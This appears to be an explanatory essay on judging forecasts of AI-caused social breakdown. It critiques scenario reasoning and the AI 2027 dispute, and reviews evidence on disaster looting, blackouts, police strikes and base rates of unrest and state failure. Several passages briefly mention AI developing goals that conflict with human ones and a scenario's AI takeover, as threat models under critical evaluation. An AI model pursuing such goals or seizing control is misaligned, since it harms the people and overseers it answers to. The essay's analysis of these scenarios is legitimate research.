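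Routes can also be connected, and a shared requirement lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose all ten routes require AI to develop goals that conflict with ours, and the chance of that is 10%. If it happens, each route has a 30% chance. Every route still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10%, instead of 26%. So a person who lists many ways for AI to cause a disaster also needs to say what those ways have in common.

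Optimists can use the same formula. If four independent safeguards each have a 50% chance of stopping a disaster, the chance that at least one works is 94%. The disagreement is then about whether the safeguards are independent, or whether one cause, such as a race between companies, could defeat them all.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probabilities by telling stories leads people to overestimate some and underestimate others. A plan's success makes a good story because it follows a single line of likely steps. Its failure is harder to picture because it could happen in many ways that each seem unlikely. Readers may therefore overestimate how likely a particular account of social breakdown is, while underestimating the likelihood of breakdown in general.

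### What a scenario is good for

Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can still be useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. Someone who can't see how software could hurt anybody may change their mind after reading a step-by-step account, even if that account is very unlikely to come true. The account also gives them a mechanism to examine, and an engineer or a police chief can point out any step that wouldn't work.

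Writing a scenario can also expose assumptions its authors didn't know they were making. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the drafting of *AI 2040*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that each country would need technology to check that the other was keeping its word, and that much of it didn't exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it. This changed which policies they thought were most urgent.

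The team had a similar experience with the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. Lifland says they tried for some time to write a version in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic. A different group of writers might have found one.

A third use is to make claims that people can check before the story ends. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and say they wrote *AI 2027* in detail so that people could later judge who was right. Checking the early steps can also change the odds of the whole story. If a story has five steps at 80% each, the chance that all five happen rises from 33% to 51% once the first two have happened, and falls to zero if any step fails.

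Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision, provided one such test. Marcus expected agents like those in *AI 2027* to remain at the demonstration stage for years. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander credits the scenario with predicting their rapid rise in early 2026. This supports the authors' view of how quickly AI improves, but it is hardly evidence about whether AI will turn against people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last moment in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. The vote on whether to slow down, the takeover and the deaths all come later.

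### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Better prose may well have won *AI 2027* more readers, but it didn't make the events it describes any more likely. Marcus calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thinks its storytelling hides a shortage of evidence. He points out that it switches from technology to politics at moments when readers might want to know how the next AI works. Its authors say that Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging. Lifland thinks this contributed a lot to the scenario's success, and Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read it.

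The AI Futures Project also lists several dangers of its own method. Authors can grow more confident while remaining confused about parts they skipped. They may think an event is likely because they have spent so long imagining it. A scenario also doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of, since it would be awkward to write that the government takes over the AI companies "with 38% probability".

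*AI 2027* tries to deal with this by including forecasts and research alongside the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that these supplements are what turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate. Marcus read the one on programming and found it thoughtful, but he notes that only one of its three forecasts gave even a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027, and that the story's ending needs much else to happen too. Alexander had already told readers of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he thought events would probably move more slowly, but readers who saw only the title could easily have missed that.

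*AI 2027* also aimed to produce better disagreements by telling a concrete story. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. This partly worked. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, thought the scenario was "way off" and published rival predictions that others could check later. But Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives people wrote, given how much attention the scenario received. Many readers argued about the year in the title instead.

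Publishing several scenarios together makes it harder to mistake one of them for a prediction. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five, as does the Centre for Future Generations' set for stress-testing policy. GO-Science, the government science office, built the UK scenarios by combining six major uncertainties in different ways, and expects the real future to include elements of each scenario. But such scenarios are difficult to prove wrong. By contrast, according to the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, the extreme concreteness of *AI 2027* makes it easy to test afterwards but harder to get right.

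### Where an idea came from, and whether it is true

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is a mistake called the genetic fallacy. Paris Marx makes it when he dismisses predictions of doom as a "science fictional storyline", though he may be right about where they came from. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) features a program that spreads itself from one computer to another, and real programs of this kind, called worms, later caused serious damage. Anyone who had dismissed the idea because it came from a novel would have been wrong. But Brunner's success is not a reason to trust novelists in general, because people remember the predictions that came true and forget the ones that failed, such as space pirates navigating with slide rules.

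An idea's origin matters when it is the only reason for believing the idea. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cause mass disorder, then realises the figure came from a few films. They no longer have a reason for saying 30%, but they haven't learned that the chance is zero. They need to make a new estimate from the historical record and the specific causes that could lead to disorder, and it could be higher than 30%.

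If a minister, a journalist and an investor all expect an AI takeover because they read *AI 2027*, their agreement adds very little to the scenario's own case. It would deserve more attention if they had each reached that view from separate evidence.

Finally, a claim is poor evidence if the person making it would have made it whether or not it was true. Marcus argues that stories about imminent superhuman AI help companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money. These companies might therefore tell investors that such AI was close even if it wasn't, though their claims may still be correct. Kokotajlo's warnings are harder to explain this way, because he left OpenAI in 2024 after a public split.

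## Does order break down when power, services or police disappear?

In many stories about social breakdown, the electricity fails or the police disappear, and within hours people are looting shops and attacking their neighbours. AI could cause such a failure, for example by helping someone attack a power grid, but what happens next depends on how people behave. Sociologists have studied this since the late 1940s, when American government agencies wanted to know whether a nuclear attack would cause mass panic. Most concluded that people in a disaster stay fairly calm and help each other, though behaviour during some police strikes has been much worse.

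### What counts as panic

People often say they "panicked" when they mean they were frightened. Auf der Heide (2004), in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, defines panic more narrowly, as irrational, groundless or hysterical flight with no regard for others. Running out of a burning building isn't panic in this sense, because it is sensible and most people who do it help others on the way. Panic usually occurs only when four conditions hold at once: people think they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the exits seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help.

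These conditions rarely coincide. The Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance. P. G. Wood questioned more than 2,000 people who had been in 952 building fires. About 5% had done something that increased their own risk, but Wood found little sign of irrational or antisocial behaviour.

News reports can exaggerate panic. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people, and a British newspaper ran the headline "Panic Kills 300". Investigators from the National Fire Protection Association found no widespread panic. Staff tried to put out the fire and went back inside for customers. Most of the dead were in a cabaret room that got the warning last and held three times as many people as its exits could handle. The comedians on stage carried on with their act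 after someone announced the fire, so people there may have been too calm.

The finding that panic is rare comes partly from the definition. Flight from a real danger is never "groundless", so a researcher who applies the definition strictly will hardly ever find panic. The descriptions of what people did are better evidence than the label, and they mostly show people warning, helping and waiting for each other. But they are weak evidence about theft, because someone who helps others out of a burning building could still steal from an empty shop the next day.

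### Looting after disasters

In *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, the sociologist Quarantelli (1994) reviewed research since the Second World War and concluded that looting and violent crime are rare during the emergency itself, at least in rich, urban countries. Often there is no looting at all, yet 70% to 90% of people surveyed in the affected area typically say they have heard stories about it.

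Ordinary crime often falls as well. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, major crimes were 26% lower than in the same month a year earlier, and burglaries fell from 617 to 425, according to Auf der Heide. Crime also fell in New York after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

Police records could understate crime after a disaster, because officers who are busy rescuing people may not write down thefts, and victims may have no working telephone. Quarantelli replies that surveys of residents don't find a sudden increase in victims either. He also points out that nearly all kinds of recorded crime fall, not only the minor offences that officers might ignore, but this is a weaker argument because a broken reporting system would lower the figures for every category.

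Large-scale looting happens in riots, and Quarantelli thinks people wrongly assume that it also happens after disasters. In the American riots of the late 1960s, local people looted openly, in groups, and with their neighbours' support. The few people who loot after a disaster tend to be outsiders who act alone and in secret, and residents strongly condemn them.

He accepts that there are exceptions. In 1989 Hurricane Hugo damaged much of the Caribbean and the south-eastern United States, but only St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, had widespread looting. Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006), in *Metaphors Matter*, summarise his explanation. The storm destroyed most of the island's buildings and left the government, including the police, almost useless. Nobody knew when help would come. The island already had a lot of crime, and resentment between rich and poor and between racial groups.

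Tierney and colleagues also criticise the common inference that soldiers prevented looting because none occurred after they arrived. Journalists often credit the National Guard (part-time soldiers under state command) in this way, but there might have been no looting anyway. The researchers' own argument has the same problem. If soldiers or extra police turn up after most disasters, the calm that follows doesn't show what people would do without them.

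### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans on 29 August 2005, and for several days much of the world believed the city had fallen into lawless violence. The police chief, Eddie Compass, spoke of babies being raped in the Superdome, a stadium where about 20,000 people were sheltering. The mayor, Ray Nagin, said on national television that people there had watched "hooligans killing people".

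Most of the worst stories were false, or nobody could confirm them. In *Myth-Making in New Orleans*, Thevenot (2006) describes how he got one of them wrong himself as a reporter for the city's *Times-Picayune*. He quoted soldiers who said that a freezer at the Convention Center, another shelter, held 30 or 40 bodies, including a seven-year-old with her throat cut. No one ever found these bodies. A military review discovered that the soldiers had heard the story while queuing for food at a nearby casino.

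After Hurricane Katrina, state officials recovered ten bodies from the Superdome and its surroundings and four from the Convention Center, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Katrina Takes a Toll on Truth, News Accuracy*. Louisiana had recorded 841 hurricane-related deaths by then, four of them from gunshots. Police confirmed four homicides in New Orleans in the week after the storm, about average for the city, according to *After the storm, US media held to account for exaggerated tales*.

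Comparing the number of homicides with the city's average makes New Orleans look safer than it was, because most of its roughly 450,000 residents had left. If about 100,000 remained, an average number of homicides would mean more than four times the normal rate per person. The count is too small to support a firm conclusion, and it was probably incomplete because the city was flooded and had no working police headquarters. It rules out the massacre people imagined, but it doesn't prove that New Orleans was as safe as usual.

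Thevenot, who did a lot to correct the false reports, writes that the looting was "definitely not a myth" and that he saw it. How far it spread is less clear. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of the congressional investigation, state police said major looting was mostly limited to the area around Canal Street, in the centre, and had ended by 30 August. But newspapers described looting after that date. The report also says that some people took food, water and clothing to survive, while others took televisions they had no power to run. Looters abandoned many of the larger items a few blocks away, still in their boxes. Tierney and colleagues concluded in 2006 that no solid data existed on how many people took part or how much they stole.

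Police in New Orleans had almost stopped functioning. They lost their headquarters, emergency call centre and most of their vehicles to the flood, and hundreds of the force's 1,750 officers were missing, some of them stuck on rooftops. But witnesses told the investigation that other parts of the city stayed relatively calm with hardly any police.

Belief in the rumours also did harm. Three days after the storm, the authorities ordered police to go after looters instead of rescuing people, which Tierney and colleagues say affected the survival chances of people still stranded. Frightening news reports deterred drivers of supply trucks and evacuation buses. Police also committed some of the real violence. On 4 September, officers shot six unarmed people on the city's Danziger Bridge, killing two.

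### How much evidence there is

There is less research on looting than the confident statements on both sides suggest. *Looting and antisocial behavior after disasters* (2025), a systematic review in *BMC Public Health*, began with 2,467 records from database searches and kept eight articles. Its main findings concern poverty and social status, trust and ties within a community, the media, and ways to prevent looting.

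The eight articles can help us decide what to look for, but we can't use them to estimate how often looting follows a disaster. To calculate a base rate, someone would have to list all disasters of a certain size, including those with no reported looting, and check each for looting by the same test. Researchers who write about looting usually pick places where it happened or where people said it did. Eight out of 2,467 records isn't a rate of looting either, because a search also turns up duplicates and papers on other subjects.

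Some researchers think the older work has become a poor guide. The sociologist van Brown (2019), in *Conflict or consensus?*, argues that inequality and social unrest are greater than when Quarantelli and others did their fieldwork. She says that widespread looting has followed certain disasters, and that the looters, much like rioters, believed they had no other way to express their grievances. If she is right, it is a mistake to distinguish sharply between disasters and riots, and angrier societies should expect more looting in a crisis. Both her argument and Quarantelli's account of the exceptions depend on a few cases.

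Researchers agree more about other crimes. Quarantelli himself said that fraud, such as false damage claims, can be common during recovery. An expert commentary in The Journalist's Resource lists sexual assault and domestic violence among the crimes that researchers now study after disasters. These crimes can do great harm without resembling mass disorder.

### Three blackouts

Blackouts are a useful test because they remove lighting, alarms and card payments without destroying people's homes. New York City lost power for about a day, starting on the evening of 13 July 1977. Looters and arsonists damaged roughly 1,600 shops, firefighters dealt with more than 1,000 fires, and police arrested over 3,000 people. People who say that a power cut is enough to cause social breakdown usually have this case in mind.

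On 14 August 2003, a much larger blackout hit about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Parts of New York again lost power for more than a day. There was scattered looting in the region, but New York's police made fewer arrests than on an average day. The city had also stayed calm during the November 1965 blackout.

Darkness alone can't explain what happened in 1977, since the same city reacted so differently in the other blackouts. That summer New York was in a heatwave and a deep financial crisis, had high unemployment, and had recently laid off thousands of police officers. It had about 1,550 murders in 1977, compared with about 600 in 2003. The time of day may also have mattered. The 1977 blackout started at about 9:30 pm, after shopkeepers had gone home, while the other two started in the afternoon or early evening, when many could still lock up or guard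 their shops. With only three blackouts, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

The most recent large test came on 28 April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:30 p.m. Smartgridsinfo (2025) reports that the grid operator had restored more than 99.5% of Spain's supply by six the next morning. In Galicia, in the north-west, the National Police recorded five crimes on the day of the blackout, compared with 13 the day before. The Civil Guard, which polices rural areas, recorded none overnight, compared with four the previous night. The crime figures come from government officials quoted by the regional news site Vigoé.

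Such small numbers can differ by chance. If the true crime rate was the same on both days, each of the 18 crimes recorded by the National Police was equally likely to fall on either day. The chance of five or fewer falling on the day of the blackout would then be about 5%, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 10%. So the figures are good evidence against a large crime wave, but only weak evidence that crime fell.

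The count also has other problems. Thirteen crimes is far fewer than a region of 2.7 million people would normally record in a day, so it probably includes only some types of offence. It also compares a Monday with a Sunday, when people have different routines. Galicia's emergency line went down for a time, and some victims may have waited until later in the week to report crimes. A fairer test would compare all crimes in Spain and Portugal dated 28 April, including those reported weeks later, with those on several ordinary Mondays.

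Many police were also on duty. Officials in Pontevedra, one of Galicia's four provinces, sent out 91 patrols in what they called an unprecedented deployment. In Murcia, in the south-east, officers worked double shifts and patrolled all night, and Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) reported no notable incidents. The national government sent extra police onto the streets across the country, according to La Moncloa (2025), the prime minister's office. The blackout in Spain therefore shows that people can stay calm for one night without electricity when they can see police and expect the power to return soon, but it doesn't show what would happen after a week or without the police.

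Longer blackouts can lead to serious disorder. In March 2019 most of Venezuela lost power for several days, and looters attacked hundreds of businesses in and around the city of Maracaibo. Venezuela already had hyperinflation and food shortages before the blackout, and New York also had serious problems before its blackout in 1977.

### When the police stop work

People who expect lawlessness have a stronger argument when the police disappear. During a police strike, homes are intact, the power is on and the shops are stocked, so a sudden rise in crime is much easier to attribute to the lack of police.

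Montreal's police went on strike on 7 October 1969. Within about 16 hours, robbers had raided at least six banks, looters had broken into about a hundred shops, and two people were dead. The authorities called in the army and the provincial police. Some of the violence came from an existing quarrel. Taxi drivers angry about a limousine company's control of airport traffic attacked its garage, and a provincial police officer died in the shooting there. But the bank robbers had no such grievance and acted because they saw that nobody would stop them.

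The best measured case is Ceará, a state of nearly nine million people that was already among the most violent in Brazil. Its Military Police, the uniformed force that patrols the streets, stopped work from 19 February to 1 March 2020 in a dispute over pay. *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) estimates that homicides rose by between 110% and 250%. In the two weeks it examines, there were 338 killings, or 169 a week, compared with an average of about 75 a week over the previous five years.

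Some police kept working during the strike. Police associations said that 65% of officers had joined it, and the state government neither confirmed that figure nor gave another. If that figure is right, about 7,200 of the force's roughly 20,600 officers were still at work, and the federal government sent up to 2,500 soldiers. Aziani therefore estimates that the number of police and soldiers on patrol fell by about half, so a full withdrawal might have had worse effects.

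### How to estimate what would have happened without a strike

To measure the effect of a police strike, a researcher needs to know how many killings there would have been without it. The previous week is a poor guide because the weekly number of killings fluctuates by chance. The same week a year earlier isn't much better, since violence can rise or fall over a year. In Ceará, for example, drug gangs were at war from 2016, and killings dropped sharply in 2018 and 2019 after the gangs agreed to a truce.

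Aziani first forecast how many homicides would have occurred without the strike. He fitted a statistical model, known as SARIMA, to the weekly homicide counts for the 267 weeks before the strike. The model relates each week's count to the counts in recent weeks and in the same season of earlier years. He then extended those patterns through the two weeks of the strike. The estimated effect of the strike is the difference between this forecast and the actual count.

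He checked the result with a second type of forecast, exponential smoothing, which is a running average that gives more weight to recent weeks:

new average = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old average

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the model gives to the latest week. Suppose α is 0.3, the old average is 60 and the latest week has 70 killings. The forecast for next week is the new average, 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 60, or 63. The latest week has a weight of 30%, the week before it 21%, and the week before that about 15%. The weights keep shrinking for older weeks, so the gang war of 2017 doesn't distort a forecast for 2020.

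Both methods would give the wrong answer if something else had pushed up violence across Brazil in the same fortnight. Aziani therefore also compared Ceará with Alagoas, another violent state in the north-east, where the police did not strike. This method is called difference-in-differences. With homicide counts, it amounts to dividing one change by another:

effect = (Ceará during strike ÷ Ceará before) ÷ (Alagoas during strike ÷ Alagoas before)

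Suppose, using invented numbers, that weekly killings rose from 60 to 150 in Ceará and from 20 to 22 in Alagoas. Dividing Ceará's 2.5-fold rise by Alagoas's 1.1-fold rise gives about 2.3, so the strike would have increased killings by about 130%, not 150%. The method assumes that killings would have changed by the same proportion in both states without the strike, which nobody can check directly. A comparison with several states would have been more reliable, but Aziani could not get suitable weekly data for them.

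All three methods indicate a large increase in killings, and the timing suggests that the police strike caused it. The officers struck over pay, not because killings were rising. Covid-19 is an unlikely cause because Ceará confirmed its first case two weeks after the strike ended.

Killings also fell quickly when the police came back, averaging about 78 a week over the next four weeks, less than half the rate during the strike. That is close to the five-year average, but the average includes the gang war, so the strike may still have left violence somewhat higher than it would otherwise have been. Even so, two weeks of weak policing did not start a self-sustaining rise in killings.

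### Other police strikes

A police strike in another Brazilian state, Espírito Santo, followed a similar course in February 2017. Officers' relatives blocked the gates of police barracks, patrols stopped, and 143 killings were reported in ten days, about four times the usual rate of three or four a day. This is a raw count, not an estimate of the strike's effect, but seasonal changes or chance could hardly explain so large a difference.

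The police strikes in Ceará and Espírito Santo were probably worse than average. Brazil had at least 715 police strikes between 1997 and 2017, including 52 mutinies by the Military Police, according to a count that Aziani cites. Strikes that lead to hundreds of deaths attract reporters and researchers, but short walkouts by office staff or detectives don't. Estimates of the average effect based on these two strikes are therefore likely to be too high.

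Police strikes in the United States have sometimes led to disorder, but not always. When Boston's police went on strike in 1919, petty crime grew into looting and violence within two days. But a 1983 study by Pfuhl, which Aziani also describes, found that strikes in 11 cities in the late 1960s and 1970s had no effect on theft and similar crimes. Criminals may not have had enough time to react, or senior officers and other forces may have filled the gaps.

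Few places have gone without police for months. Denmark did after September 1944, when the German occupiers arrested much of the police force and disbanded the rest. Robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to about a hundred. This still left most of the city's several hundred thousand residents unharmed, and ordinary life continued until the war ended the following May.

### What separates calm from disorder

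| Case | What failed | Policing | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | Power | Reinforced | Less than a day for most people | Calm in the regions with reports |
| New York, 2003 | Power | Working | About a day | Mostly calm |
| New York, 1977 | Power | Working but overstretched | About a day | Widespread looting and arson |
| New Orleans, 2005 | Nearly all services | Mostly lost | Several days | Looting, with far less violence than reported |
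| St. Croix, 1989 | Nearly all services | Mostly lost | Several days | Widespread looting |
| Montreal, 1969 | Police | On strike | About 16 hours | Looting, robberies and two deaths |
| Ceará, 2020 | Police | Cut by about half | 12 days | Killings more than doubled |

Policing seems to matter more than electricity. In the table, the two calm cases both had working police forces, and the places that lost most of their police all had serious trouble. New York in 1977 shows that having a police force isn't always enough to keep order. These cases are famous partly because of how they turned out, so any percentages worked out from the table would be unreliable.

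Whether order breaks down also depends on what a place was like beforehand. Hugo hit many places, but only St. Croix had widespread looting. The police strike in Ceará took place in a state with powerful gangs that wanted to kill their rivals and could now do so at less risk. Aziani tentatively estimates that a 1% cut in police presence raises homicides by 1.5% to 5%, but there is no reason to expect the same figure in a city with few gangs. Japan has very little violent crime, and after the 2011 tsunami, recorded crime in the three worst-hit prefectures fell by 18%, though there were some thefts from empty homes and shops.

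The effect of inequality on looting is harder to isolate, because St. Croix, New Orleans and the New York of 1977 all had a lot of crime and struggling public services as well as deep divisions between rich and poor. The eight articles in the 2025 review link looting to poverty and weak social ties, but don't show how much either adds once crime and policing are taken into account. Van Brown's argument that inequality now makes looting more likely is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a full set of disasters.

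The length of a disruption matters mainly because people run out of supplies and stop believing that help will come. *A Failure of Initiative* reports that Pearl River County, Mississippi, had some looting straight after Katrina, but the problems largely ended once officials could hand out food, ice and water. At the Superdome, officials promised buses day after day, and people grew more restless each time the buses failed to arrive. But when people know the police are absent, some will take advantage within hours, as happened in Montreal.

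Preparation can also help. Before Katrina, the sheriff of Plaquemines Parish, a rural area south of New Orleans, moved his patrol cars to high ground, sent his records north and evacuated his prisoners. His officers could work as soon as the storm passed, and he reported no major problems with law and order. The New Orleans police had kept emergency generators on lower floors that could flood. Plaquemines had far fewer people to police, but the contrast suggests that a scenario in which the power fails should also include a reason the police can't cope. Perhaps the same attack cuts off their radios and emergency lines.

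In nearly all of these places, help also came from areas that were still functioning. Soldiers went to Montreal, St. Croix and Ceará, and more than 72,000 military personnel eventually responded to Katrina. If a disaster disabled the police in every region of a large country at once, no neighbouring region would have officers to spare. None of these cases was like that, so anyone predicting such a disaster must rely much more on the inside view.

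## How often do crime waves, unrest and state failure strike modern countries?

Police strikes and blackouts show how people behave once something has failed. To judge a prediction of breakdown, a forecaster also needs to know how often modern countries get into serious trouble. Researchers usually count this in country-years, meaning one country observed for one year. If 20 civil wars start among 100 countries over ten years, that is 20 in 1,000 country-years, or 2% per country per year.

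World averages can mislead. Between 1955 and 2003, about one country in 50 entered a major political crisis each year, but among long-established rich democracies the rate was closer to one in 400. Rates also depend on what a dataset counts as an "event", which may be a civil war in one and a climate march in another.

### Crime waves

US homicides rose by nearly 30% in 2020, the largest one-year increase since the FBI began keeping records, according to ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026). The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports a murder rate of 5.0 per 100,000 people in 2019 and 6.6 in 2020. The rate was still 6.6 in 2022, then fell to 6.0 in 2023, 5.1 in 2024 and 4.1 in 2025, which equals the lowest rate since the FBI's national estimates began in 1936.

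The fall has continued in 2026. The FBI's early figures show 23% fewer murders from January to June than a year before. *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (Lopez and Boxerman, 2026) found an 18% drop in 30 cities over the same months, which left homicide 31% below its level in the first half of 2019. *Murders plunge 15% in America's biggest cities* (Contreras, 2026) reports the newest count, in which homicides in the first nine months of the year were down 15.2% across 66 large police agencies. All these counts are preliminary, and they don't contradict each other, because they cover different places and months. Homicides rose in some cities, including New York, where they were up 24.5%.

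Nobody has a good explanation for the fall. Adam Gelb, who runs the think tank that published Lopez and Boxerman's figures, told the Associated Press that the cause is "about as clear as a glass of milk". If experts can't explain a change this large even after it has happened, we shouldn't put much trust in claims about what will cause the next one.

Only some types of crime also rose in 2020. The rates of serious assault and car theft rose by 12% and 13%, while robbery fell by 9% and other theft by 10%. A forecast of "more crime" would have been right for some offences and wrong for others, so a useful forecast has to specify the offence.

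A rise of nearly 30% in a year has happened once in about 90 years of national estimates, but rises of at least 10% are much more common. There have been three since 2006, in 2015, 2016 and 2020.

Other countries have had much larger crime waves. Homicide is the easiest crime to compare, because police rarely miss a killing and countries define it more consistently than theft. The table's figures for other countries are rounded from national statistics and United Nations data.

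| Country | Years | Homicides per 100,000 people | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1963–1980 | 4.6 to 10.2 | More than doubled in 17 years |
| United States | 2019–2020 | 5.0 to 6.6 | About a third in one year |
| Russia | 1990–1994 | 14 to 33 | More than doubled in four years |
| Mexico | 2007–2011 | 8 to 24 | Tripled in four years |
| El Salvador | 2014–2015 | 62 to 103 | About two-thirds in one year |
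| Ecuador | 2019–2023 | 7 to 45 | More than sixfold in four years |

The increase in Mexico's homicide rate was roughly equivalent to the American rise of 2020 happening four years in a row. The worst waves came after a state broke up, as in Russia, or where gangs were fighting each other and the government. Waves can also reverse, as in El Salvador, where the official homicide rate fell to about 2 per 100,000 people by 2024, after the government locked up more than 80,000 people.

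Even in Ecuador in 2023, when about one resident in 2,200 was murdered, the national government kept working. The crime wave was a disaster for residents, but it was not state failure. It also took years to build, whereas people who predict sudden lawlessness usually mean within days or weeks.

### Unrest

The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) counts incidents of unrest. Its researchers use news reports and information from local organisations to record the date, place, type and participants of each event, with separate categories for peaceful protests and riots. A gathering of three people can count as a protest. ACLED counts each day in each place separately, so a riot that lasts five days in each of four towns becomes 20 events.

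Totals that include peaceful protests can make disorder seem more common than it is. ACLED recorded more than 10,600 demonstrations in the United States between late May and late August 2020, but about 95% of them were peaceful. The number and size of the riots are a better basis for estimating the risk of disorder.

The International Monetary Fund's Reported Social Unrest Index measures press coverage instead. In *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports*, Barrett, Appendino and colleagues (2020) searched major American, British and Canadian news outlets for articles that name a country and contain words such as "protest", "riot" or "revolution", excluding those with words such as "Protestant", "anniversary" and "movie". For each month, they divided the number of matching articles by the average monthly number of all articles over the previous year, then scaled the result so that every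 country averages 100.

A month counts as a major event if the index is higher than in the months on either side and is either in the country's top 2% of months or at least four standard deviations above the country's average. Articles about unrest must also exceed a tenth of the country's usual monthly coverage. The researchers then checked the articles behind each event and removed 99 mistakes. One was in Denmark, where the search had picked up articles about "tax protest" parties in the 1987 election.

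This left 581 events in 130 countries between January 1985 and May 2020, or about one per country every eight years. The thresholds depend on each country's own history, so a peaceful country can have about as many "major events" as a violent one. The average rate of about 12% a year is therefore not a typical country's chance of riots. The index is good for identifying when a country had unusual unrest, but poor for comparing levels of unrest between countries.

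Many of the events are also not riots. *Reported Social Unrest Index* (Barrett 2024), an update that runs to July 2024, lists both the French riots of July 2023 and climate protests in the Netherlands. The violent struggle between Ecuador's government and gangs in January 2024 raised the index but did not meet the test for an event, although a forecaster interested in mass disorder would surely have counted it before the Dutch protests.

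For rich democracies, a short list of riots may be more useful. Between 1990 and 2024, rioting spread to several cities and lasted at least four days in France in 2005 and 2023, in England in 2011 and 2024, and in the United States in 2020. Adding the Los Angeles riots of 1992, which killed more than 60 people, makes six in 105 country-years. That rate gives each country about a 6% chance of such riots in a year and a little over 40% in ten years.

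This rough estimate is too high for rich democracies in general, because France, Britain and the United States have more riots than countries such as Norway and Finland. It also counts riots that fell short of mass disorder, since police contained some of them in most places on most nights. The national government stayed in control in all six cases. A prediction that a large Western country will have serious riots within ten years is therefore fairly safe, with or without AI, and its success would be weak evidence that society was breaking down.

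### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830 to 1832

Many people expect AI to cause unrest by taking jobs, as in Barak's worked example. The best-measured precedent is the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, when farm labourers in rural England smashed threshing machines, burned haystacks and demanded higher wages. Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk, had given them much of their winter work until machines began to do it faster.

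The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth studied these riots in *Rage Against the Machines* (2020). They used farm advertisements in old newspapers to find which parishes had threshing machines, then compared the results with records of unrest. Riots were about twice as common in parishes where advertisements mentioned the machines.

That alone doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots, since farmers might have bought them in places where their relations with workers were already bad. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Heavy soils suit wheat, and early threshing machines worked best on wheat, so farmers there had more reason to buy one. Parishes with heavier soil did have more machines and more riots. This supports a causal link as long as soil didn't lead to unrest in some other way, such as by making work more seasonal.

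The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work nearby, and stronger where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made labourers poorer. If AI has similar effects, unrest should depend partly on how easily people who lose their jobs can find new ones.

The study is strong evidence that labour-saving technology can cause riots, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Caprettini and Voth compared places within one wave of unrest, which economists chose to study because it happened. Calculating a base rate would require a list of labour-saving inventions that includes those that didn't lead to riots. The timing also fits poorly with predictions of sudden breakdown, because the threshing machine had existed for more than 40 years by 1830. The state did not fail, either. It tried nearly 2,000 people, hanged 19 and transported about 500 overseas.

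### Coups, civil wars and failing states

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA, keeps one of the best-known lists of political crises. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, used it to study countries with at least 500,000 people. They included three kinds of event:

- civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths in total and at least 100 a year
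- genocides and mass killings of political opponents
- "adverse regime changes", such as a sudden loss of central authority, a radical revolution or a large shift from democracy to dictatorship

They counted events in the same country less than five years apart as one episode, and found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years.

Rich democracies had two episodes in 882 country-years, based on 18 countries that were democratic for the whole period: the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and 13 countries in western and northern Europe. One was in France in 1958, when an army revolt in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic. The other was the conflict in Northern Ireland, listed as lasting from 1971 to 1982. Neither stopped the national government from ruling most of the country.

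With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.8% a year. Choosing countries that we know stayed democratic also makes the rate look lower. If we add Greece, where army officers seized power in 1967, and Israel, where the first Palestinian uprising began in 1987, the rate doubles to about 0.4%.

Other researchers have counted particular kinds of crisis. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) studied 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and estimated the risk of civil war at different income levels. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded (the plotters held power for at least a week). Adam Przeworski and colleagues (1996) calculated how often democracies ended between 1950 and 1990. The coup rates in the table below assume about 150 countries, and the last column applies each yearly rate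 over ten years.

| Event | Yearly rate per country | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force episode, all countries | 1.9% | 17% |
| Task Force episode, 18 rich democracies | 0.2% | 2% |
| Civil war, poor country (10th percentile of income) | 2.0% | 18% |
| Civil war, country with median income | 1.2% | 11% |
| Civil war, rich country (90th percentile) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Coup attempt, all countries | 5% | 40% |
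| Successful coup, all countries | 2.5% | 22% |
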